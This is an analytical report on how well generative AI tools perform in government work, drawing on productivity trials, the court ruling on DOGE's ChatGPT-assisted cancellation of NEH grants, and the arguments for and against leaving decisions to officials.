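Australia's federal government ran an earlier trial, from January to June 2024, with more than 5,765 licences. The Digital Transformation Agency says that government agencies nominated the staff, so this was not a random sample either. Its *Productivity* reports users' estimates that Copilot saved them 1.1 hours a day on summarising, 1.0 on first drafts, 0.9 on meeting minutes and 0.8 on searching. Together, these savings would add up to nearly four hours a day. The Digital Transformation Agency describes the figures as probable upper limits, since they assume that people do each task daily, and only a third of participants used Copilot every day.

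The Australian evaluation is more useful for understanding what reduces the time saved. Users almost always had to edit drafts for their audience, and some reread whole documents to check for invented facts. Up to 7% said Copilot made a given task take longer, and this share was highest for slides. About 65% of managers thought Copilot had improved their teams' work, but in another survey 61% of managers could not confidently tell which work came from it. Managers' opinions of its effect on quality may therefore be based partly on what their staff told them.

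Smaller pilots relied on the same kind of estimate. In British Columbia, 30 staff thought ChatGPT saved them 4.6 hours a week, or about 55 minutes a day, according to the Ministry of Citizens' Services' *The CITZ Research, Statistics and Records Division takes generative AI to work*. The ministry still advised against buying licences for everyone, because free versions were good enough for most purposes. In a trial with 2,500 licences, British government programmers reported saving 56 minutes a day with coding assistants, according to the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports the official warning that answers about different tasks may overlap and that users may have been optimistic.

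### A randomised trial at Ireland's central bank

Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, ran a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, which also regulates the country's insurers. Staff chose either to answer questions about an insurer's annual solvency report or to analyse a large set of insurance data, and first did a practice version unaided. The researchers then decided at random who could use a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Enthusiasm should therefore have been about equal in both groups, and any later difference was more likely to come from the tool. Markers didn't know which answers came from which group.

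| | With the tool | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Document answers, score out of 4 | 2.21 | 1.89 |
| Document task, minutes | 33 | 50 |
| Data answers, score out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 |
| Data task, minutes | 33.5 | 32.5 |

The group with the tool scored 17% higher on documents and took 34% less time. On data, it scored 12% lower, with no significant difference in time. DBT found the same pattern in its observed sessions, with gains on reading and losses on spreadsheets, but this study's samples are large enough to take seriously.

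Part of the 17% probably comes from the wording of the questions. One question was whether the firm had clearly documented its organisational structure. Of the people without the tool, 35% wrote little more than "yes" or "no", which earned at most 1 point out of 4. Fewer than 5% of those with the tool did so, because the tool tends to write at length. The score rewards longer answers as well as better understanding. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and practice scores, the gain falls to about 12%.

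People with data skills chose the data task, and those working without the tool scored over 90%, which left little room for improvement. The trial therefore shows that a 2024 model made competent analysts perform worse, but it provides little evidence about officials who struggle with spreadsheets. About a quarter of participants dropped out of each task, participants reported their own times, and the tool sometimes failed for up to three hours during the week of the trial.

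Staff who had done badly on the practice document gained the most, with their average score rising from 1.38 to 2.12. Everyone else who used the tool also finished faster. The group with the tool did better on questions whose answer was in one place in the report, but worse on questions that required facts from all over it. The warehouse worker's claim is the second kind of task, because the caseworker has to connect facts from different parts of the file.

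Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, registered a similar test with Australian policy staff. Each person would do four invented tasks, two with AI and two without, so differences in ability between people would matter less. Senior officials from outside the study would mark the answers. The plan was for only 10 to 20 participants, and the registry lists no results.

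### Satisfaction, and staff with disabilities

Users generally liked Copilot. In the cross-government trial they gave it 7.7 out of 10 for satisfaction, and 82% wouldn't want to go back to working without it. In DBT's diaries 72% were satisfied and under 1% dissatisfied, though about a fifth didn't answer. These findings are more reliable than the estimates of minutes saved, since people know whether they like a tool even if they can't say how much time it saves.

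DWP also compared users with non-users. After all its adjustments, users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher. The quality figure measures how pleased people were with their work, and nobody assessed the work itself.

Some people with disabilities benefited in much more specific ways than saving a few minutes a day. A DBT official with a hearing disability used to concentrate so hard in meetings that they could miss something just by taking a sip of water, and Copilot's record of the discussion removed that worry. At DWP, a user with ADHD found it easier to focus when many people were talking. Dyslexic and dyspraxic staff in the cross-government trial said they struggled less with emails. Some people at DBT who spoke English as a second language also wrote more confidently.

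DBT found that neurodivergent staff, a term that includes people with ADHD, autism or dyslexia, were more satisfied with Copilot and more likely to recommend it, but the statistical support for this is modest. DBT compared seven health and disability groups on two measures and accepted a one-in-ten risk of a false alarm on each test. Chance alone would make about one or two of the 14 comparisons look significant, and DBT found three. The interviews are better evidence here than the tests because people described exactly what had changed for them.

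The average time saved is therefore a poor basis for deciding who gets a licence. A department could reasonably give Copilot to a deaf official even if it saves them no time. DBT found that some users struggled to readjust after losing their licences at the end of the pilot, and that people with disabilities seemed to struggle most.

### Does saved time produce more work?

DBT concluded that it had no robust evidence that time savings raised productivity, meaning the amount and quality of work that people produce in the time they have. This is mostly because the evaluation didn't measure productivity. It had no measurements from before the pilot, and it didn't count briefings, decisions or anything else the department produces. DBT acknowledges that productivity gains weren't a key aim and that it collected little data on them. Its only evidence against a gain is that the few colleagues without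 Copilot whom it interviewed hadn't noticed one.

Saved minutes might not add up to more work getting done. If the caseworker drafts a letter to the hospital 20 minutes faster and the hospital still takes three weeks to reply, the claimant waits as long as before. Five minutes saved between meetings may be too short to start anything else. Copilot can also shift work to other people. If an official uses it to write a six-page briefing in the time two pages used to take, a director has four more pages to read.

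Users believe they put the saved time to good use. At DWP, 89% of those who answered a question about it said they did other work, and about 60% said they improved the quality of what they were doing or planned ahead. Some DBT staff mentioned training or a lunchtime walk, so not all of the time saved goes into getting more work done.

Information Age's *Treasury releases Microsoft Copilot trial results* describes a 14-week trial with 218 staff at the Australian Treasury and reports that a mid-level official would need to save only about 13 minutes a week to offset the tool's cost. If British costs are similar, a tenth of the claimed 26 minutes a day would be enough, provided that staff use the saved time productively and the tool's errors don't outweigh the savings.

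### A trial that would settle the question

All these trials tested old models. The Irish experiment ran between April and July 2024, according to the registry entry for *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, and the main British trials ended by March 2025. Evaluations also come out slowly. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) appeared 18 months after that trial ended. Current models are much better at calculation and code, so the poor results on spreadsheets are the most likely to be out of date. A new survey of users would still have the same weakness as the old ones, because using a better model doesn't help people guess how long a task would have taken without it.

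A good trial would begin with work that a department already counts, such as benefit claims. It would record each team's output for a few months, then choose at random which teams get the assistant. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes experiments that randomise single decisions, decision-makers or groups of decision-makers. Randomising whole teams is best here, because a caseworker who has the tool for only half of her claims may carry over habits from one half to the other, and colleagues who sit near each other share drafts and tips.

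The comparison teams would keep whatever tools they already have, because few offices are still without AI. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 55% of British public-sector workers surveyed use generative AI at work, up from 22% in 2023, and DWP gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025. The trial would therefore measure what a paid assistant adds to the free one, which is what a department needs to know before it buys.

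The main measure would be the number of correct decisions per hour of staff time. The department's systems can count the decisions. To check whether they are correct, experienced officials would decide a random sample of the claims again from the full files, without knowing which team had handled them. This would catch the missed hospital letter, which a survey of users can't. The trial should also track how long claimants wait and how many win on appeal. It should run for about a year, because people may get better with the tool or start checking it less. The results should include everyone in the chosen teams, even those who never open the assistant, because otherwise they would again mainly reflect the keen users.

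Policy work has no such count, so the department could instead give both groups the same invented request from a minister and have senior officials mark the advice without knowing who wrote it, as Leigh and Wong planned to do. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses randomised trials to measure productivity gains, but its tasks don't require the specialist knowledge that accounts for much of an official's value.

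Such a trial would not have to be huge. If staff turned all of the 26 minutes into extra work, output would rise by about 6%. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

where s is how much output normally varies from one person to another and d is the difference that the trial should be able to detect. This gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If s is 25% of average output, n is about 280. People in the same team tend to resemble each other, so a trial that randomises teams needs more of them. With teams of ten and a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.1), the number rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 530 in each group. To detect half the effect, a 3% rise in output, the trial would need four times as many people, or about 2,100 in each group. DWP gave out 3,549 licences.

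## What happened when ChatGPT helped decide which grants to cancel?

In March 2025 two US officials used ChatGPT to save time in choosing which grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects. By 3 April they had ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. She reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

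NEH awards grants through a slow process in which panels of experts review applications, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens advises, and the chairperson decides. The agency had almost never canceled a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the agency, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, and in those cases the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

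### From staff ratings to cancellation letters

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, their programmes and grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In another order that day, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". In response, NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to these subjects. The staff did not cancel any grants themselves, but Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, later testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination.

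Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. They came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created in January to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", which he later admitted were subjective. On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants and noted that the $322 million still unspent could "presumably be clawed back".

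Wolfson gave the two men the staff's spreadsheet the next day. Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to end among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description with a standard prompt, which began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be factual, under 120 characters, and start with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, the prompt also included an instruction to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description" (ACLS, 2026).

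Fox copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to McDonald. He didn't tell McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 31 March Fox wrote that "we're getting pressure from the top" and asked McDonald to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

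McDonald replied on 1 April that some of the rationales showed no connection to DEI, and that there was "no justification" for cancelling those grants. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

DOGE drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature at the bottom and sent them from an email address outside NEH, mostly on 2 April. One version gave several reasons, including the President's agenda and a material failure to comply with the grant's terms, but didn't mention DEI. DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had complied. A historian who received that letter could not have learned that her project had been marked for cancellation because of a sentence ChatGPT wrote, so she could not have corrected it.

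### How many grants went through ChatGPT?

| Group | Grants |
|---|---|
| Descriptions that Fox put to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Ended with a DEI label | 1,057 |
| Ended without a DEI label, by subtraction | roughly 350 to 420 |
| Biden-era grants spared | about 40 |

The first figure comes from ACLS and the others from McMahon, except for the range. She gives no total for the grants that DOGE ended without a DEI label, so the range comes from subtraction, starting with either the "more than 1,400" cancelled grants or the 1,477 on the lists.

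ChatGPT did not produce all of the 1,057 DEI labels. According to ACLS, Fox himself marked as DEI every grant that NEH staff had flagged as a risk. So at most 1,057 grants were canceled because ChatGPT answered "yes", and probably far fewer.

DOGE ended about nine in ten of the grants that ChatGPT did not label as DEI, because they dated from the Biden years and didn't seem to fit the new administration's priorities. Most of the grants it kept were for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. ChatGPT's answers therefore probably changed the outcome for few grants. They mainly gave the officials a written reason for cancelling each of several hundred grants, which would have taken two people much longer to write.

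### Why the answers could not support a decision

Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and testified that he didn't know how it understood the term. The executive orders hadn't defined it either, as the plaintiffs pointed out in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). People who want the government to stop funding DEI may still disagree about whether the term covers diversity training, research on racism or any book about a minority. Without a definition, nobody could say which of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, so nobody could measure its error rate.

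The words "at all" made the problem worse by broadening the question. The executive order had told agencies to identify grantees with funding to "provide or advance" DEI, but Fox asked whether a project had any relation to it. A history of segregation relates to equality whatever its argument, and nearly every humanities project involves somebody's culture or promises to reach a wider public. A yes-or-no answer also hid differences of degree, which the staff had at least tried to capture in their ratings.

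The officials read only the short descriptions, which were also all that ChatGPT was given. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at no applications, project websites or other supporting material. Reading 1,162 applications for half an hour each would take one person about 581 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, while the whole operation lasted about three weeks.

One of the projects was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials to favour plastics, with effects on waste management, and ended with "#DEI". The explanation is a fair summary of the project, but it doesn't link the project to diversity, equity or inclusion. It was also about 180 characters long, well over the prompt's limit.

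McMahon mentions ChatGPT's tendency to hallucinate, but most of the rationales she quotes describe the projects accurately enough. The mistake is in the label ChatGPT chose based on the description, so an official who checked only the facts would have missed it. This differs from the invented court cases and false references that usually make the news. She also suspects that the repeated requests signaled that the officials wanted reasons to cancel, which led ChatGPT to supply them. That is plausible but untested. Fox could have tested it by rewording the question, for instance to ask whether promoting DEI was the project's main purpose, and comparing the answers.

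Fox already had a better check in the ratings from NEH staff, who knew the agency's work and had rated these grants "not applicable". Each "yes" from ChatGPT contradicted their judgement. In a careful review, an official would have opened the application whenever the two disagreed, but Fox used the disagreements to add grants to the list.

### What the court held

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three separate grounds.

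**Lack of statutory authority.** Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to make grants and gave DOGE no power over them. The government relied on the President's executive orders and on a regulation that lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities. It also argued that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon answered that an executive order cannot create a power that Congress withheld, and that the regulation applies only "to the extent authorized by law". The orders made DOGE an adviser to agency heads, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't, and his testimony conflicted with his email of 1 April.

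The First Amendment bars the government from viewpoint discrimination, which means penalising private speech because of the opinion it expresses. The government argued that it need not pay for every kind of speech, citing cases in which the Supreme Court had let Congress limit what public money supports. McMahon agreed that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had never excluded DEI from NEH's work, and had told the agency to support projects on minority and tribal cultures. DOGE had taken back existing grants, which paid for the recipients' own speech, because of the views it thought they expressed. For the grants without a DEI label, she found that DOGE had illegally punished a perceived association with the Biden administration.

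The legal outcome here depends on the officials' motive, so it doesn't matter that many of the labels were wrong. The plastics historian could win without showing that the project had anything to do with DEI.

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to give people equal protection of the law. McMahon held that DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as explicit grounds for ending grants. The government denied classifying grants that way and argued that it needed only a rational reason, such as reducing waste. McMahon applied the stricter tests that courts use for these characteristics, and added that the cancellations would also fail the lenient test the government wanted.

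Two projects about veterans show what she meant. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, because it would recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, because it "focuses on veterans". ChatGPT also labelled as DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans after the Civil War. Asked during his testimony why he agreed, Fox said that "it's focused on a singular race".

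The equal protection ruling may be the easiest of the three to challenge. DOGE sorted projects by subject rather than by recipients' race, and a white historian can write about Colfax. McMahon treats a project's focus on a race as a racial classification, and a higher court might want more argument for that step. The finding on authority looks much stronger because it depends mainly on who ran the process, and the emails leave little doubt about that.

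### Who made the classifications?

The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's work. It said in its brief that Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context of the grants and to "inform" the rationales. McMahon rejected the distinction, writing that when officials adopt a model's classifications, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and copied the answers into its own lists. The government could not point to one case in which Fox had disagreed with a DEI rationale and spared the grant.

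The government's argument could not have helped it much, whatever ChatGPT's role was. If ChatGPT merely informed the decisions, Fox and Cavanaugh made them and the government is responsible in the ordinary way. If ChatGPT in effect made them, officials had let it do so, and Fox admitted that he had not instructed it to avoid discriminating by race.

McMahon harshly criticised how DOGE used AI, but her order does not restrict AI tools. It forbids the government to enforce these cancellations or to repeat them on the same or similar grounds. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) could wrongly give the impression that using AI was the offence. Her reasoning would also apply to a process without a language model. Fox's keyword list counted as an explicit classification by itself, and DOGE needed no rationale from ChatGPT to end grants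 simply for being "Biden-era". She had already provisionally blocked the cancellations on First Amendment grounds in 2025, before the court had evidence that ChatGPT was involved.

A more accurate model wouldn't have made the cancellations lawful. Even if it had identified exactly the projects that promoted DEI, DOGE would still have had no authority to cancel their grants, and it would still have been targeting them for their viewpoint, with fewer mistakes.

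### The order and the appeals

The order requires the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and notify the recipients. It does not require immediate payment, and NEH may still act against individual grants on lawful grounds.

This limit on the order matters because the government argued that the case belonged in a different court. The Tucker Act sends contract claims for money from the federal government to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, and the government said a dispute over cancelled grants is such a claim. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that lend some support to that argument for challenges brought under administrative law. McMahon found this case different because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority, and asked her to void the cancellations rather than order payment. Several other district judges have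 made the same distinction, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether it is valid.

The government had 60 days to appeal against the May judgment, but it is unclear whether it did. Jurisdiction would be an obvious ground for appeal, and the viewpoint ruling is also open to dispute. In a separate case about education grants, judges of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit seemed to doubt that such cuts were viewpoint discrimination, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*. But they were only asking questions at a hearing, and that court's decisions don't bind judges in New York.

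The plaintiffs are separately appealing McMahon's dismissal of their claims about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, and the appeals court for the Second Circuit was due to hear argument on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

### People at every stage

People were involved in every cancellation, and on paper the process looked like several layers of review. NEH staff rated the grants, Fox wrote the prompt and copied the answers, Cavanaugh helped choose which grants to cancel, and McDonald received the lists before the letters went out.

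Nobody who knew the grants had the power to save them. The staff knew the agency's work but could only supply ratings. McDonald saw that some of the rationales made no sense and said so in writing, but DOGE overruled him. Fox and Cavanaugh could have saved grants but didn't read the applications. McDonald's experience shows that an official who reviews a model's output needs authority as well as information and time.

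It is also unclear whether Fox wanted a check. He testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, which asks for arguments on only one side. Most worries about human review concern people who trust a machine too readily, but Fox's main problem seems to have been that ChatGPT gave him what he was looking for. Training him to spot its errors would have done little good, because he agreed with its answers under oath, even about the Colfax documentary.

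More reviewers of the same kind would not have improved the decisions, but NEH's ordinary procedure would have helped. If DOGE had needed a finding about each recipient's compliance, someone would have had to open the file, and the staff who disagreed with ChatGPT would have had a reason to take part.

Outsiders could not see how little review had taken place. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned the keyword searches or ChatGPT. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. By then, some of the officials' messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, were gone. McMahon declined to impose sanctions for the loss, partly because the surviving emails and spreadsheets had already proved the plaintiffs' case.

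## What are the arguments for and against leaving decisions to people?

Putting an official in charge doesn't guarantee a good decision. People decided to cancel the humanities grants, and they decided badly. There are still serious arguments for leaving decisions to officials. A useful test is whether each argument would still hold if a model made fewer mistakes than officials do. If it wouldn't, it is an argument for waiting until the models improve.

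### Someone must be answerable

A person who loses money or rights because of an official decision should be able to find someone who must explain it, can correct it and will face consequences if it was careless. Nobody can discipline a model, sue it or vote it out, so a person should make the decision.

The premises seem right, but they don't fully support the conclusion. A minister answers for thousands of benefit decisions without having seen any of them, and a director could answer in the same way for a model she approved. The best reply is that this kind of responsibility does little for an individual. The director can truthfully tell the warehouse worker that the system gets 97% of claims right and that she was reasonable to adopt it, but he still has nobody to answer for the refusal of his own claim.

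An official's signature doesn't ensure accountability. A caseworker who signs 200 recommendations a day would take the blame for refusals she had no time to examine, while the manager who set that workload might never hear about them. The accountability argument supports giving a named official the time and power to reopen a claimant's case, but it doesn't require officials to make every decision. A more accurate model wouldn't weaken the argument, because although fewer people would be wronged, each would still need someone to answer for the decision.

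### A refused claimant needs the real reasons

A claimant can contest only the reasons he knows about. If the letter says he showed no good cause when the real problem was a misread date, he will waste his effort sending proof that he was in hospital. Rystrøm and colleagues pointed out that a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer. A caseworker knows why she refused a claim, so she should make the decision.

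This argument assumes that the official knows why she decided as she did. People are often wrong about what influenced them, and sometimes they hide it. Some of the letters that cancelled humanities grants gave noncompliance with the grant's terms as a reason, though nobody had checked for it. But a court can question an official, while a model asked the same questions would only produce another plausible paragraph. The judge in the grants case learned how the two men had chosen which grants to cancel partly because they had to testify under oath.

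A department can test whether a document, such as a hospital letter, affected a model's decision on a claim by running the claim again without it. If the answer stays the same over many runs, the letter probably made no difference. This check isn't possible with a caseworker, who can't be made to forget the letter and decide again. But it doesn't show whether a document that affected the decision did so for a lawful reason.

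This argument has little to do with accuracy. A model could be right 99% of the time and give the other 1% of claimants a false explanation. Better methods of tracing how a model reaches its answers would weaken the argument, but developing them is a separate problem from making the model more accurate.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Some judgements depend on things that aren't in the case file. A social worker may notice that a child goes quiet when a stepfather walks in, or that a father whose letters sound hostile is mostly frightened. A model has only the written record, so the person who was in the room should decide.

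This argument is strong in child protection but weak in much other work. The caseworker has never met the warehouse worker. She has the same 60 pages as the model, and she may not read them all. Unwritten impressions can also be prejudice. An official who "just feels" that an applicant is lying may be reacting to his accent. The best reply to these objections is that many facts reach the file only because someone went looking for them, and a department that decides everything from files has less reason to send anyone to look.

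Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested how well a model could follow social work from the written record. They worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency, which worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long. The agency supplied 52,748 casenotes on 720 families. Most of the families also had a service plan, which lists activities such as learning to control anger or working with a mediator.

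The researchers picked 100 cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. They used Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, because they could run it on their own machines and keep the families' records away from outside companies. The model summarised each note, then answered yes or no to whether the summary showed work on a particular activity. Moon also read and labelled all 6,031 notes, and asked two co-authors at the agency about the unclear ones.

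The researchers measured agreement between Moon and the model with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If guessing would produce agreement half of the time, 80% agreement gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes it missed |
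|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did best on short cases, where caseworkers mostly followed the plan. It could also sort notes by theme, such as custody or mental health, although the researchers checked only some of those labels by hand. The themes showed that in the longest cases the notes moved away from the plan as new problems came up. The co-authors at the agency thought a tool might help by prompting caseworkers to revisit an outdated plan.

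Caseworkers would most want help with long cases, but in these the model too often reported progress. It counted any mention of safety as work on a "safety plan", a term with a specific meaning in social work. It also failed to link a hospital's initials and a mental health form to a parent's treatment.

One of its difficulties, unrelated to reading, was deciding what counted as progress on a plan. One plan called for separated parents to settle custody with a mediator, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them to arrange visits. The agency's co-authors said management might not count this as progress, because mediation was outside the caseworker's main duties. But they added that it might count, since caseworkers often step outside their duties to build trust with a family.

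The figures are weak evidence about current models. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and this version has 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by 2026 standards. It was given each note on its own, with the names removed, so it often couldn't identify which parent a note was about. A strong model with the whole file would probably avoid most of the mistakes over initials and names. But even that model could not settle whether the reluctant mediation was progress, because the agency's own staff could read the plan either way.

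The study also did not compare how two social workers would label the same notes separately, so a kappa of 0.47 may be far below human agreement or fairly close to it. Nor did it ask the model whether to close a case. Moon and colleagues conclude that language models should support caseworkers' decisions and not replace them. The mediation example supports that conclusion better than the table does. A more accurate model weakens the argument from missing facts only in cases where those facts were already in the file.

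### One mistake in thousands of cases

Different officials tend to make different mistakes, while a model can make the same mistake in every similar case. Spreading decisions among many people therefore limits how many claimants a single fault can affect.

Suppose each caseworker wrongly refuses 5% of late claimants who were in hospital, and a second caseworker reviews every refusal. If their mistakes are independent, both wrongly refuse 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of these claimants. Now suppose a model is wrong on only 1% of all claims, but that 1% includes every late claimant who was in hospital. The model refuses all of them, and running it again produces the same refusals.

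However, caseworkers' mistakes aren't really independent, because caseworkers share a staff guide. If it still gives the 13-week limit, they will all apply it. A repeated fault is also easier to correct than scattered ones. Once someone finds it, the department can search for every affected claim and correct them together, provided it is willing to look. It can't search in the same way for mistakes that officials made because they were tired.

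Australia's Robodebt scheme is the standard example of a department that didn't leave decisions to people, though it used data matching and arithmetic rather than a language model. From 2015 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months seemed to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no income. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people and often left them to disprove the figures. Despite years of complaints, it kept using averages as the sole basis for debts until late 2019. A royal commission reported in 2023, and an inquiry found the next year that a former department head had misrepresented legal advice about the scheme. Robodebt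 shows how far one automated fault can spread, but officials designed and defended the scheme, so it also shows a failure of human judgement.

A more accurate model weakens this argument, because it has fewer faults to repeat, but doesn't eliminate it. A department will probably send a better model more of its cases, and departments that buy from the same supplier will share any faults that remain.

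### Officials who stop deciding

Caseworkers should go on deciding claims, because checking a decision takes much the same skill as making one, and people keep a skill by using it. If they stop, after a few years nobody in the office may be able to tell when the model is wrong.

Medicine provides some evidence for the second premise. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the aid, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods without running an experiment, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The finding also may not apply to judging good cause, which is a different skill from spotting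 growths on a screen.

A department could protect its caseworkers' skill without having them decide every claim. For example, they could decide a random tenth of claims without seeing the model's answer, which would also let the department track how often they and the model disagree. This might be enough for experienced staff. New recruits are a harder problem because they learn on the easy claims, which a department would hand to the model first.

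A more accurate model makes officials more likely to lose the skill of recognising its errors, because they would see fewer of them and get less practice. They would also have fewer errors to catch, so whether this loss matters depends on how serious the rare errors are.

### The case against officials

The strongest evidence against leaving decisions to people is that the outcome depends so much on who decides. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), compared US officials who handled asylum claims. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. The effect is milder for benefit claims. Maestas, Mullen and Strand, in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), estimated that the choice of examiner could change the decision for about 23% of applicants for US disability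 insurance.

A single model with fixed instructions would remove much of this variation between officials, making decisions fairer. But it could also be consistently wrong, for example by refusing every Colombian. Models can be arbitrary too. In the Amsterdam tests, rewording a prompt changed the gap between groups. And disagreement between officials is sometimes informative. In the Canadian agency, it revealed that nobody had settled what a caseworker's job includes, and a model that always gave the same answer would have hidden this.

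Officials are also slow, and waiting does harm. Suppose 800 people with valid claims each wait eight weeks for a caseworker who makes no mistakes. Together they go without money for 6,400 weeks. If a model decided on the same day but wrongly refused 3% of them, 24 people would have to appeal. If each appeal took 40 weeks, those 24 people would together go without money for 960 weeks.

On these invented numbers, the model does far less harm in total but concentrates it on 24 people. The calculation also holds only if all 24 appeal, because anyone who believes a wrong refusal letter never gets the missing payments, whereas people who wait eight weeks usually get theirs in the end. Deciding is also not always the slow part, since a model would still have to wait for the hospital's reply.

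Many determinations apply fixed rules. If the pension age is 67, an official who checks it against a date of birth adds nothing except the chance of a mistake. This is a good argument for automation but not for language models, because ordinary software can apply the rule identically every time, and anyone who can read the code can check it. Language models are useful for reading untidy evidence, but cases with such evidence usually require judgement too. If a rule allows "four weeks, or longer with good cause", for example, counting the weeks is arithmetic, but deciding whether the cause is good takes judgement.

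The best argument against leaving decisions to people may be that a department can test a model before letting it decide anything. It can run 10,000 invented claims through the model, changing one detail at a time, which would be impractical with a caseworker. The reply is that a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a claimant produce more than a million combinations (2^20), and experienced officials would have to supply the right answer for each one tested, so the department would still need their skill. Even so, a department would probably learn more about the model from an incomplete test than it knows about most of its staff.

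### Diella, the Albanian AI "minister"

One argument against leaving decisions to people is that some officials are corrupt, while a model gains nothing from a bribe. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made this argument for Diella, a system that uses OpenAI's models and began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's services website. That September, Rama presented it as a member of the cabinet. According to Tirana Times (2025), Diella would oversee all public procurement and be immune to bribes, threats and favouritism, and tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption".

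There is no public sign that Diella has decided any tenders. It helped people apply for government services online but had not yet begun assessing bids, according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which relays a New York Times report. In August 2026 the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

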